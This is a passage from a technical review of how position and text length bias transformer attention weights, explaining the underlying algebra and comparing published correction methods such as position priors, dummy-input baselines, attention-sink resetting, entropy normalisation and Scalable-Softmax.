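In GPT-2's first layer, one can separate the effect of position from that of content with some algebra. The input at position i is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. If we ignore the normalisation step, the key is a sum of two parts as well, and so is the score that a given query assigns to it. Call the parts c for content and s for position. The softmax raises e to the power of the score, which turns the sum into a product:

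$$e^{c_i+s_i}=e^{c_i}\,e^{s_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{c_i}\,e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{c_j}\,e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the position factors of three tokens are 1, 2 and 4, so the head favours recent tokens. If all three have the same content factor, their attention weights are 0.14, 0.29 and 0.57. These weights are the head's position prior, the attention each token would get from its position alone. If one token instead has a content factor of 6 and the others have 1, that token gets a weight of 0.50 in first position and 0.89 in last position.

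The separation is only approximate, because normalisation divides the vector by a number that depends on both the token and its position. It also applies only to the first layer. In later layers, each vector contains content from other tokens, and the feed-forward networks have combined position and content in ways that cannot be expressed as a sum of the two.

The query bias adds a term to the attention score that depends only on the token receiving attention. *Attention Bias and Positional Encoding (GPT2)* computes this term for the position vectors and finds that it favours nearby tokens in the first layer. In the later layers that Ran-Milo and colleagues studied, it favours the first token of the text. The same term can therefore produce opposite position biases in two layers of one model.

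### Why stacked layers favour early tokens

Even if every head attends uniformly, content from early tokens gains influence from layer to layer, because it can reach a later token both directly and through the tokens in between. Rollout multiplies the layers' attention matrices, which adds up all these routes and gives each token's share of the final vector of token 4.

| Model | token 1 | token 2 | token 3 | token 4 |
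|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Two layers | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| Three layers | 0.720 | 0.200 | 0.064 | 0.016 |
| Two layers, half residual | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned this into a general theory in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. They treated the mask as a graph with an arrow from each token to every token that may attend to it. Content travels along the arrows, one step per layer. Only the first token has a route to all others, and because softmax weights are never exactly zero, every arrow carries some content. Under mild limits on the size of the model's matrices, they proved that the first token's share of the content approaches 1 exponentially as the number of layers grows.

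The same happens more slowly when each token can see only a fixed number of preceding tokens. If a model lets every token attend to a whole prefix, the influence converges on the prefix, and each prefix token keeps a share. This is consistent with Gu and colleagues' finding that attention sinks in such models are spread over the prefix tokens.

Positional encodings usually pull the other way. ALiBi, for example, subtracts a penalty from each score that grows with the distance between the tokens. In a single layer, attention then falls off exponentially with distance. Across layers, there are more routes to a distant token than to a near one, and the two effects compete. For a token x positions back in a model with t + 1 layers and a penalty of m per position, Wu and colleagues show that the influence is proportional, up to constant factors, to

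$$\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-xm}$$

The binomial coefficient counts the routes, and the exponential penalizes distance. The expression peaks near x = t/(e^m − 1). With m = 0.5, the peak is about 6 tokens back in a model with 5 layers and 37 tokens back in one with 25. These numbers show only the trend, because the constant factors can move the real peak. RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on position, has a similar but weaker effect if the model relies on the slowest rotations.

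Wu and colleagues tested the theory on small networks that had to find the right label among eight items. In the training data, the correct item was equally likely to be in any position, so any preference for a position had to come from the architecture. Deeper networks favoured early items more strongly, and both ALiBi's penalty and RoPE reduced this preference. When the training data favoured the first and last items, networks with positional encoding learned to do the same, so position bias can also come from the data.

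### The pull of residual connections

The theory predicts that the first token ends up with all the influence, but Wu and colleagues acknowledged that deep language models show no such collapse. The theory left out the residual connection, which carries each token's own content to the next layer without mixing it with that of other tokens. The last row of the table above gives the residual connection half the weight in each layer. The final token then has the largest share of influence and the two middle tokens the smallest, the same U-shape seen in models that overlook information in the middle of long inputs.

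In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly attention contributes in each layer, whereas Abnar and Zuidema's rollout assumes that it contributes half. They compared the predicted influence of each position with gradients in ten models on three text collections. The error was the average distance the predicted influence would have to move to match the gradients, as a fraction of the text's length. It was 0.62 without residual connections, 0.60 with the fixed half and 0.09 with the measured values.

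For the ALiBi models, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed all content from the attention scores and still came within 0.02 to 0.15. This is strong evidence that architecture determines most of the average profile, though an average over 1,000 texts does not show how much a particular word mattered in one of them. Even with the residual connection, an infinitely deep model still collapses onto the first token if attention keeps a fixed share in every layer.

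Herasimchyk and colleagues measured trained models, so training could have produced part of the pattern. Chowdhury tested a 24-layer version of Qwen2 with random weights. The influence of each position already formed a lopsided U, and removing RoPE made almost no difference. After training, the broad shape remained, with added spikes at the boundaries between documents.

Chowdhury also calls the stacking effect the true origin of attention sinks, but this overstates its role. A sink is a high attention weight inside a head, whereas an untrained model's weights are nearly uniform, and Gu and colleagues saw sinks appear only after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps. Stacking gives early tokens influence through many routes even when all weights are equal. That influence is real, so a correction that removed it along with the sinks would make the explanation's scores less faithful.

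### LayerNorm and recent tokens

Residual connections give recent tokens more total influence across layers, but they don't explain why the attention weights within a layer might also be higher for recent tokens. In *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that LayerNorm, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size before attention, can cause this bias even without positional encoding.

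The uniform example shows roughly how it works. Suppose the four tokens start with unrelated (orthogonal) vectors of length 1. After one layer of uniform attention, each token's vector is the average of its own starting vector and those before it. Neighbouring tokens have averaged over nearly the same words, so their vectors are more alike. However, averages over more words are also shorter, and the two effects cancel, so the dot product of token 4's vector with each of the four vectors is 0.25. Rescaling all vectors to length 1 leaves only the similarity. The dot products with tokens 1 to 4 become 0.50, 0.71, 0.87 and 1.00, so token 4 now gives its highest scores to recent tokens.

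Kim and colleagues proved the result for the second layer of a simplified transformer without learned parameters, then simulated it with ten tokens. They measured how often the later of two preceding tokens got the higher score, with 50% meaning no bias. The figure was 50.15% for unrelated token vectors with 16 entries. It rose to 64% when the vectors shared a common component, as those of trained models usually do, and adding a residual connection lowered it to 59%. With 64 entries, the bias was smaller in every case. The simulations show that LayerNorm can favour recent tokens, but they leave out feed-forward networks and RoPE, so they don't show how large the effect is in a real language model.

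### Why no single curve fits

Position bias is hard to describe with one curve. Residual connections, for example, strengthen the influence of recent tokens on the output but, in simulations by Kim and colleagues, weaken the preference for recent tokens within a layer. Correcting single-layer weights therefore requires a different curve from correcting rollout scores.

The curve also varies between layers and heads. In the larger DINOv2 models, the classification token is the main sink in early layers, and image patches become the main sinks in later layers. Fesser and colleagues found heads in DINOv2-L that had a sink for nearly 80% of images alongside heads that never had one, so a curve averaged over both kinds of head describes neither.

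A single head's attention pattern can even change with the text. Ran-Milo reproduces an example from Llama 2-7B in which a head attends to many different tokens in computer code but almost only to the first token in Wikipedia text. Suppose the sink receives 0.8 of the attention in one text and 0.1 in another, and a certain word receives a tenth of the rest in each. The word's weight is 0.02 in the first text and 0.09 in the second. Subtracting the average for its position, 0.055, would make the word look unimportant in the first text and important in the second, although its share of the remaining attention is the same.

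## How can the effect of position be measured and removed?

The easiest part of position bias to remove is the part that would exist even if attention were uniform. Dividing each token's incoming attention by what its position would receive under uniform weights corrects for this part. In the four-token example, attention is already uniform, so every token scores exactly 1. Dividing by the number of queries that can see each token works less well, since it still left the early tokens with higher scores in that example.

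Suppose now that the third token is relevant, and that tokens 3 and 4 each give it twice as much weight as any other token.

| | token 1 | token 2 | token 3 | token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming attention | 0.488 | 0.238 | 0.225 | 0.050 |
| Expected under uniform weights | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| Ratio | 0.94 | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.80 |

Raw incoming attention ranks the relevant token third, while the ratio ranks it first. The other three tokens are equally irrelevant, but their ratios differ slightly because the relevant token takes weight from them only in the last two rows. Those rows make up more of a late token's total than of an early one's.

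The uniform baseline needs no data, but it corrects only for the mask. To correct for attention sinks and learned preferences for certain positions as well, researchers have to estimate the position prior from the model itself.

### Learning the prior from ordinary prompts

One way to measure the effect of position is to collect attention weights from many texts and find the usual weight at each position. Ren, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Entropy Is Not Enough* to predict the length of a model's answer before the model starts writing, which helps a server group requests of similar length. Their predictor, ESTP, averages the final vectors of a prompt's tokens in two ways. One average gives more weight to tokens with high attention, and the other gives more weight to tokens after which the model is uncertain what comes next. ESTP then combines the two averages equally into one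 vector.

The attention comes from the last layer. Ren and colleagues correct it in three steps:

1. From the training prompts, estimate each head's usual incoming attention π for every combination of prompt length and relative position, with both divided into ranges.
2. In a new prompt, compute each token's incoming attention a in each head.
3. Look up π for that head, length and position, and compute the corrected score r.

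$$r=\log a-\alpha\log\pi$$

The number α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a head usually gives attention of 0.02 to tokens near the start and 0.002 to tokens near the end. An early token with 0.03 has 1.5 times the usual amount, and a late token with 0.006 has 3 times. With α = 1, their scores are 0.41 and 1.10, so the late token ranks higher, but with α = 0.5, the scores are −1.55 and −2.01, and the early token still ranks higher. Ren and colleagues used α = 1, which makes r equal to log(a/π).

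The correction works only if important and unimportant words balance out at each position across the training prompts. If most prompts end with the question, the prior for the final positions includes some of the question's real importance, and the correction removes it. The prior is also fixed for each head, so it cannot adapt to a head that behaves differently in code and in prose.

Ren and colleagues measured the remaining bias by correlating each prompt's token scores with a baseline for the greater visibility of early tokens. After correction, the mean correlation fell from 0.54 to 0.085, and the median from 0.52 to 0.13. The correction removed most of the position effect, but random scores would also have a correlation of about zero, so a separate test is needed to show whether the corrected scores still contain anything useful.

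Ren and colleagues ran two such tests. In the first, the corrected scores had a correlation of 0.62 with a gradient-based measure of how much each token contributed to the length prediction. In the second, three annotators rated the importance of every token in 240 prompts. They considered 68% of the tokens in the top 30% by corrected attention important, and these made up 46% of all the important tokens. For the top 50%, the figures were 64% and 74%. These figures imply that the annotators considered roughly 44% of all tokens important, which is also how often a random selection would have been right.

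Corrected attention therefore does better than chance, but Ren and colleagues did not report either test for raw attention. Raw attention might have agreed with the gradients and the annotators just as well or better.

An ablation on Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, is the only test of usefulness that includes uncorrected attention. With the correction, predicted length differed from actual length by an average of 95.92 tokens (the mean absolute error), compared with 104.26 without it. The error fell by between 5 and 14 tokens on all three types of prompt, though the largest improvement came from a test set of only 113 prompts. These results suggest that the correction makes attention more useful for predicting length, but a gap of eight tokens is not overwhelming evidence, because another table lists an average error of 86.82 for the same model, apparently with the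 same settings but possibly on different data.

### Running the model on a reference input

Averaging attention over ordinary prompts mixes the effect of position with the effect of the content that usually appears there. Reference-input calibration avoids this by measuring attention on an input with no relevant content. In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) developed a version for question answering, where a model reads a set of retrieved documents, only one of which contains the answer.

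They first looked at questions that Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, got wrong when the right document was tenth out of 20. For each document, they averaged the attention its tokens received from the last position of the prompt, over all heads and layers. The result was a U-shaped curve, with high attention on the first and last documents and low attention in the middle. Shuffling the documents left the curve in place, so their content was not the cause. However, the tenth document received more attention when it was the right one than when it was a random one. Attention therefore depended on both position and relevance, and Hsieh and colleagues assumed that the two simply add up:

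$$\mathrm{Attn}(\text{doc},k)=\mathrm{rel}(\text{doc})+\mathrm{bias}(k)+\varepsilon$$

Here k is the document's position and ε is noise. To find the bias, they measured the attention that a meaningless dummy document received at position k. Subtracting this from the attention the real document received there cancels the bias and leaves the document's relevance, minus a constant that is the same for all documents. For example, if the first document gets 0.010 and a middle one gets 0.006, while the dummy gets 0.008 and 0.002 in the same positions, the corrected scores are 0.002 and 0.004. The middle document now ranks higher.

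Hsieh and colleagues tested the assumption by moving documents around in 100 examples. If one document gets more attention in, say, third place than in twelfth, another document should too, and this held for 83% of the pairs they compared. If one document gets more attention than another when each is put in third place, it should also get more when each is put in twelfth. This held for 72%, where chance would give 50%. In the other 28%, which document got more attention depended on the position they were compared in. A baseline that depends only on position can't correct this, because it subtracts the same amount from both documents.

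The correction still greatly improved retrieval. Recall@3 is the share of questions for which the right document ranks among the three highest-scoring.

| Method | 10 documents | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Raw attention | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Likelihood of the question given the document | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Attention minus dummy attention | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Raw attention did little better than chance. But the right document was always in the middle, where raw attention is at its greatest disadvantage. A correction that ranked all middle documents too high would also do well on this test, so the test does not show that the corrected ranking is free of position bias.

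One can also keep the documents and replace the question. Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024), in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, did this to improve the order of search results. Their method, in-context re-ranking, works as follows:

1. Give the model all the documents, followed by the search query.
2. For each document token, add up the attention it receives from the query's tokens over all heads and layers, and divide by the number of query tokens.
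3. Repeat this with "N/A" as the query, and subtract the second score from the first.
4. Discard tokens whose result is unusually negative, and add up the rest for each document.

Because the query comes last, the model can reuse most of its computation from the first run, so the second run adds only about 30% more computation. With "N/A" as the query, Chen and colleagues found high attention on documents at the beginning and end of the input, but also on titles, names and punctuation. Subtracting this baseline removes all of these effects together, so any improvement cannot be credited to removing the effect of position alone.

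They used Llama-3.1 8B to test the effect of leaving out the calibration. The first two columns below show how close the relevant documents are to the top (nDCG@10), and the last two show how many are among the top five (recall@5). Higher is better for both.

| | SciFact | FiQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the "N/A" baseline | 76.1 | 38.1 | 55.9 | 72.6 |
| Without it | 71.3 | 28.8 | 52.1 | 64.4 |

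The average gain was 7.1 points on the first pair and about 6 on the second. (The paper's text gives 9.3 for the first pair, but that is the gain on FiQA alone.) Using all the query's tokens instead of just the last one made an even larger difference. The method was about as good as having the same model write out a ranking, averaging 49.1 over eleven collections compared with 48.6 for the written rankings, and it took less than half the time.

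If the correction had removed all position bias, the order of the documents would hardly affect the score. Order made little difference on MuSiQue, where scores ranged from 55.6 to 56.8. On TREC-COVID, a collection of medical articles, the score was 66.8 with the documents the search engine ranked highest placed first, 69.8 in random order, and 72.8 with the highest-ranked documents last, next to the query. Some of this difference may not be bias, because with a causal mask, reordering the documents changes what the model computes as well as where it attends.

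An "N/A" query also cannot reveal a bias that appears only with a real query. Chen and colleagues found that their scores favoured documents that repeat the query's words. They blame this for a weak result on DBPedia-Entity, a collection where many wrong documents mention the right names. The method scored 35.3 there, compared with 41.4 for the written ranking.

Both 2024 methods require extra runs of the model. The dummy-document method needs about one run per position, and Hsieh and colleagues hoped that others would find a method that needs less computation. Later work still subtracts a baseline or divides by one, but often computes it from ordinary inputs, as Ren and colleagues did. The main experiments of Ren and colleagues, and of the 2025 and 2026 vision-language studies described next, do not include either of the 2024 methods, so it is unclear whether the baselines that need less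 computation are as accurate.

### Averaging over images, orders or words

Vision-language models process an image as a sequence of patches. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) studied how such models name objects in unusual places, such as a large piece of ham in an office. In the image encoder of LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, they noticed that patches in the same positions received attention in many different pictures. They averaged each layer's attention over all pictures of the same size, subtracted this average from the attention in each picture, and set negative results to zero. The remaining attention is unusually high for its position.

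With these corrected maps, Merlo and colleagues found that the model attended more to objects it named correctly, mostly in the middle layers. They did not show the same analysis without the correction, so the correction's effect on this result is unknown. The average may also include attention to objects as well as bias. If photographers tend to put objects near the centre, subtracting the average makes central objects look less important than they were. Setting negative numbers to zero also loses information, because a patch just below its average then looks the same as one that got no attention.

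A balanced design solves the problem of typical positions. In *Logit-Attention Divergence*, Xian, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a caption and several images, and asked which image matched. For five examples, they rotated the images so that the right one appeared in every position equally often, then averaged the attention each position received in each layer. Relevance affects all positions equally in this average, so the differences between positions are mostly bias. For a new example, they divided the attention on each image by the average for its position, using the two layers with the most attention on images.

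In a test on LLaVA-OneVision-8B with four similar-looking images, guessing would be right 25% of the time. Choosing the image with the most raw attention was right 42.4% of the time, and choosing the one with the most corrected attention was right 64.4% of the time. The correction also reduced the standard deviation of the success rate across the four positions from 37.7 to 10.2 points. This is the clearest evidence for any of the four averaging methods, because the test compares raw and corrected attention directly and puts the right answer in different positions.

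The paper describes a model that attends to the right image but names the wrong one. On this harder test, that is true only after the correction, because the model's answers were right 49.6% of the time, more often than its raw attention.

Xian and colleagues also argue that a single prior cannot correct the model's answers, because the position the model prefers depends on where the correct image is. For attention, they do use a single prior per layer, but a difference between positions remains, which suggests that this prior does not capture the full effect of position either.

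An average can also be computed from a single example. In *Disentangling Semantic Attention from Structural Bias in the Attention Manifold*, Jiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) average the attention that each image patch gets from the words of the accompanying text. They treat attention that a patch gets from every word, regardless of meaning, as bias. Their method, SPAR, subtracts between one and two times this average from each word's attention to the patch. It subtracts more from patches whose vectors have widely varying entries, since this is typical of sinks.

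This baseline fits the particular image, including sinks that appear in no other image. However, subtracting it may remove valid attention when several words describe the same place. Suppose "brown", "dog" and "running" have attention weights of 0.12, 0.15 and 0.12 on a patch showing the dog. The average is 0.13, so subtracting it in full leaves 0.02 for "dog" and nothing for the other two, although all three words describe what is in the patch. Jiao and colleagues give the example of "a red silk skirt" and try to limit the problem by varying the amount they subtract.

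### Resetting attention sinks

A full position prior may be unnecessary when most of the bias falls on one or two known tokens. Merlo and colleagues set all attention to the start token to zero in the language model that reads their image patches, then rescaled each row to sum to 1. This works even when the sink's share of attention varies between texts, a case in which an average fails. In the earlier Llama 2 example, a sink took 0.8 of the attention in one text and 0.1 in another, so a word that got a tenth of the rest had weights of 0.02 and 0.09. Removing the sink and rescaling gives the word a weight of 0.10 in both texts (0.02 / 0.2 and 0.09 / 0.9).

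Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, reset the sink to an average value instead of removing it. They train language models on pairs of better and worse responses and give important words more weight. To find these words, they ask a model which response is better and record how much attention each token receives from its one-word verdict. They do this with the responses in both orders and average the results, which balances out any preference for the first or second response. The first token of each response, the sink, still has a large weight. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this weight averages 8.25%, although a response has more than 350 tokens on average and the first is usually part of a stock opening phrase.

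Huang and colleagues set the first token's weight to 1/n, where n is the number of tokens in the response, and rescale the others so that all the weights sum to 1 again. With five tokens and weights of 0.60, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05, the first becomes 0.20 and the others double to 0.20, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10. Rescaling keeps the proportions among the other tokens, so it doesn't remove any position bias among them.

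The trained model did slightly worse on three of four scores when Huang and colleagues left the sink in place. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 58.3% to 57.3%, its ArenaHard score from 52.1% to 51.6%, and its MT-Bench score from 7.19 to 6.93 out of 10. Its score on the version of AlpacaEval that controls for length rose from 60.8% to 61.1%, although the paper's text reports a decline on every benchmark. These differences are small and are weak evidence about whether the corrected weights identify the words that decided the verdict.

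Jiao and colleagues object that sinks are only the most visible part of a wider bias, so correcting them one by one leaves the rest of it in place. Resetting a sink also assumes that its attention had no effect, which was false for some sinks in DINOv2.

### Subtract or divide?

Ren et al. and Xian et al. subtract the logarithms of the weights, which amounts to dividing one weight by another. The other baseline methods subtract the weights themselves. The right choice depends on how position and content combine.

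Inside a single head, the effects of position and content roughly multiply, as the softmax formula showed for GPT-2's first layer. In that example, three tokens had position factors of 1, 2 and 4. Suppose the third token has a content factor of 6 and the others have 1. The upper half of the table shows that division gives the two irrelevant tokens the same score and the relevant one six times as much, while subtraction gives the irrelevant tokens different scores.

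In the lower half, one head attends only by position, another only by content, and the score is their average. The effects of position and content are now additive, and subtraction is the method that treats the two irrelevant tokens equally. The baseline in each half is the score each token would get if all three had the same content factor.

| | token 1 | token 2 | token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head: weight | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.89 |
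| Baseline | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Weight minus baseline | −0.11 | −0.21 | 0.32 |
| Weight divided by baseline | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1.56 |
| Average of two heads: weight | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Baseline | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Weight minus baseline | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.21 |
| Weight divided by baseline | 0.56 | 0.66 | 1.46 |

Real models contain heads of both kinds and many in between, so an average over all of them fits neither rule exactly. Hsieh and colleagues compared the two rules on such an average by checking whether the difference in attention between two documents at one position predicted the difference at another. The rank correlation was 0.76 for plain weights and 0.75 for their logarithms, which is too close to favour either rule. For a single head, division is better supported by the algebra.

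The two methods also fail in different ways. Division can exaggerate tiny weights. If a token normally gets 0.0001 and now gets 0.0005, its ratio is 5, although it still receives almost no attention. Subtraction can exaggerate small relative changes in sinks. If a sink's weight rises from 0.80 to 0.84, the difference of 0.04 may be larger than the weight of any ordinary word. Resetting the sinks first and then dividing should reduce this problem, although none of these studies tested the combination.

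### Correcting the reading or changing the model

Most of these corrections happen after the model has run. Ren, Chen, Merlo and their respective colleagues change only the scores they compute from the model's attention, not the attention itself. Xian and colleagues also use the corrected attention to adjust the model's answer, which raised accuracy from 49.6% to 71.1% with four similar images, but the network still ran unchanged. Huang and colleagues use the corrected weights to train a new version of a model.

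Hsieh and colleagues used the corrected scores to rank documents, and then also to change the attention weights while the model was running. They rescaled the weights within each document so that documents with higher corrected scores got a larger share, and kept the total for all documents the same. They changed only the last 16 of 32 layers, because changing earlier layers could make the generated text unstable. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to real search questions with 20 documents. Tulu is another open model with seven billion parameters.

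| Position of the right document | First | Tenth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, original | 71.9 | 47.3 | 50.7 |
| Vicuna, changed | 66.4 | 56.2 | 51.8 |
| Tulu, original | 56.9 | 35.3 | 46.6 |
| Tulu, changed | 57.2 | 43.1 | 61.5 |

Across all the experiments, accuracy rose in 22 of 24 cases. It fell in the other two, both with Vicuna when the right document came first, where the original bias had helped. Even after the change, Vicuna's accuracy was ten points higher with the right document first than tenth, so evening out the attention did not make accuracy equal across positions.

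Attention sorting is a simpler remedy that puts the documents with the most raw attention at the end of the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. It had a higher average accuracy than the changed attention in five of eight combinations of model, dataset and number of documents. The two approaches can also work together, as adding Hsieh and colleagues' change to a different reordering method improved the average in all eight.

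Jiao and colleagues also change the model's attention, but only in the first two layers. They subtract the average over words, then give part of the removed attention back to the remaining patches. They give back more when the remaining attention is concentrated in a few places. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, this raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 from 76.7% to 85.2%. The model made fewer false claims but missed more objects, with recall falling from 90.4% to 85.7%. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 55% to 49%.

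Subtracting the estimated bias does not fully explain results like these. In another test, a user wrongly denies the model's correct answer. The model then answered 41.7% of questions correctly with the full method and 33.9% with only a defensive prompt. When Jiao and colleagues left out the step that gives attention back, the figure was again 33.9%, so removing the bias without that step did no better than the prompt alone. On the same questions without the false denial, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 60.8%.

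Better answers from a model with corrected attention show that the new attention is more useful, but not that it explains the original model, which computed its answers with the biased weights. Hsieh and colleagues compared Vicuna's raw attention with its answers to 712 questions it got wrong. For each question, they split the documents into a half with more attention and a half with less, then looked for the document whose wording was most similar to the answer. It was in the half with more attention 74% of the time. Position may have independently increased both the attention a document received and the model's use of it, so this match does not prove that attention caused the errors. But if the model did rely on an irrelevant first document, that document's high raw weight was accurate, and a correction towards relevance would hide the source of the mistake.

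## How does the length of a text or passage distort attention, and what corrects it?

Length affects attention weights in two ways, which need different corrections. Attention weights sum to 1, so each token's weight tends to shrink as a text gets longer. This dilution makes weights from different texts hard to compare. Comparisons between passages in the same text are distorted by accumulation, in which a longer passage tends to collect more total attention than a short one because it has more tokens.

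### More tokens, smaller weights

Suppose a head gives one relevant token a score of 5 before the softmax and gives every other token a score of 0. Since e⁵ is about 148, the relevant token's weight in a text of n tokens is

$$w=\frac{148}{148+(n-1)}$$

| Number of tokens | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the relevant token | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.015 |
| Weight multiplied by n | 60 | 129 | 146 |
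| Weight divided by the average weight of the other tokens | 148 | 148 | 148 |

The relevant token matches the query equally well in all three texts, but its weight falls by a factor of 41. Dividing its weight by the average weight of the other tokens corrects this, because both weights have the same softmax denominator, which cancels and leaves e⁵. Multiplying by the number of tokens, n, doesn't work here. It assumes a baseline of 1/n, the weight every token would get under uniform attention, but in the short text the relevant token takes 60% of the attention and leaves the other tokens well below 1/n.

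An attention sink spoils this correction. If one of the other tokens is a sink with a score of 8, it raises their average weight, and the ratio falls to 4.8 among 100 tokens and 114 among 10,000. Using the median weight of the other tokens, or leaving out the sink, brings the ratio back to 148.

### Dilution changes what the model computes

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution in BlockSearch, a 0.6-billion-parameter model they trained to name the document that answers a query. They gave it between 500 and 10,000 documents at once. Position numbers restart with each document, and documents cannot attend to each other, so adding documents does not move any of them further from the query. This separates the effect of length from that of position much better than an ordinary prompt would.

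At layer 19, where the model determines the first digit of its answer, they split the attention output into a part from the correct document and a part from all the others.

| Number of documents | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the right document's part, relative to the whole output | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Size of the whole output | 47.5 | 45.4 | 43.0 | 36.9 | 30.3 |
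| Correct answers | 95.8% | 75.2% | 43.8% | 18.8% | 0.2% |

The output shrank by only about a third, but content from irrelevant documents almost completely replaced content from the right one. The small weight on the right document therefore accurately reflected how much it contributed to the output. Dividing it by the average weight of the other tokens would show how well the document matched the query, which is useful for comparing texts of different lengths, but would greatly overstate the document's contribution.

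Gollapudi and colleagues found a problem besides dilution when they checked the scores before the softmax, which dilution does not affect. With 500 documents, at least one head in layer 19 gave the right document the highest score for 98% of queries. With 10,000 documents, this fell to 8%, although one table in the paper lists 100%, which contradicts the rest of the analysis. Rescaling a head's weights does not change their order, so it cannot help when every head gives a wrong document the highest score.

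### Entropy also depends on length

Entropy, which measures how evenly a row's attention is spread, has a maximum of log n, so it can be higher in a longer text even if the head behaves in the same way. Some hallucination detectors, such as the one van Dijk (2026) describes in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, use the divergence from uniform attention instead. This equals log n minus the entropy, so it also depends on length. The usual correction is to divide the entropy by its maximum:

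$$H_{\text{norm}}=\frac{H}{\log n}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1, but whether it removes the effect of length depends on what the head does. The table compares three heads, each in a 100-token text and a 10,000-token text.

| Attention pattern | Tokens | Entropy | Divergence from uniform | Entropy / log n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over all tokens | 100 | 4.61 | 0 | 1 |
| | 10,000 | 9.21 | 0 | 1 |
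| Even over ten tokens, none on the rest | 100 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.50 |
| | 10,000 | 2.30 | 6.91 | 0.25 |
| One token's score 5 above the rest | 100 | 2.51 | 2.09 | 0.55 |
| | 10,000 | 9.15 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

For the head that attends to everything, dividing the entropy by log n removes the effect of length completely. For the head that always picks ten tokens, the raw entropy was already constant, so dividing by log n introduces a length effect. For the head with one relevant token, all three measures change with length.

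*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves more generally that, as a text grows, normalised entropy approaches 1 if the scores stay within a fixed range and 0 if only a fixed number of tokens keep any weight. The second case covers models that apply the softmax only to the k highest scores, because their entropy cannot exceed log k, as *DashAttention* (2026) points out.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, tested how longer inputs affect attention in a 345-million-parameter model they had trained on texts of about 8,000 tokens. They kept the last 8,000 tokens the same and added earlier text until the input had 64,000. For the same 16 query tokens at the end, average attention entropy rose from 4.44 to 7.07. Attention also became more spread out relative to the maximum possible entropy, log n, with the ratio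 rising from about 0.49 to 0.64.

With a causal mask, n grows by one with each row, so each row needs its own log n. Comparing a row's entropy with that of other rows of similar length in the same head would avoid assuming a formula. Ren and colleagues took a similar approach when they estimated their position prior separately for different prompt lengths.

Even a perfect length correction would not show which tokens receive the attention. If a head swaps the weights of an attention sink and a crucial fact, its entropy stays the same. Hu and colleagues found a clear example in NSA and HiLS, two models that select a fixed number of text blocks for each query. Between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens, their entropies changed by an average of only 0.31 and 0.20, respectively. Yet when the task was to find one fact in a long text, HiLS still ranked a block with the fact first in at least one layer in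 98% of cases at 64,000 tokens, while NSA did so in only 10%.

### Making the softmax depend on length

Instead of correcting the weights afterwards, one can build a model whose attention does not fade. In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) first let a small language model learn a separate multiplier for its attention scores at each length up to 1,024 tokens. The learned multipliers grew roughly with log n. Scalable-Softmax, or SSMax, therefore multiplies every score z by s log n before the softmax, where s is a number that each head learns:

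$$w_i=\frac{e^{(s\log n)z_i}}{\sum_j e^{(s\log n)z_j}}=\frac{n^{sz_i}}{\sum_j n^{sz_j}}$$

If the highest score is more than 1/s above the next highest, its weight approaches 1 as the text grows. If all scores lie within a range smaller than 1/s, even the largest weight approaches 0. With Nakanishi's example value of s = 0.43, 1/s is about 2.3. The table shows the weight of a token whose score is 5 or 2 above all the others.

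| Number of tokens | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 5, ordinary softmax | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.015 |
| Lead of 5, SSMax | 0.995 | 0.9996 | 0.99997 |
| Lead of 2, ordinary softmax | 0.069 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |
| Lead of 2, SSMax | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

Attention weights still depend on length under SSMax. As a text gets longer, the weight of a token with a large lead approaches 1, while the weight of a token with a small lead slowly fades. With a lead of 5, the relevant token's weight is about 20,000 times the average of the others among 100 tokens, and about 400 million times among 10,000. An SSMax head therefore needs a different correction, dividing the logarithm of this ratio by log n, which gives 2.15 at every length.

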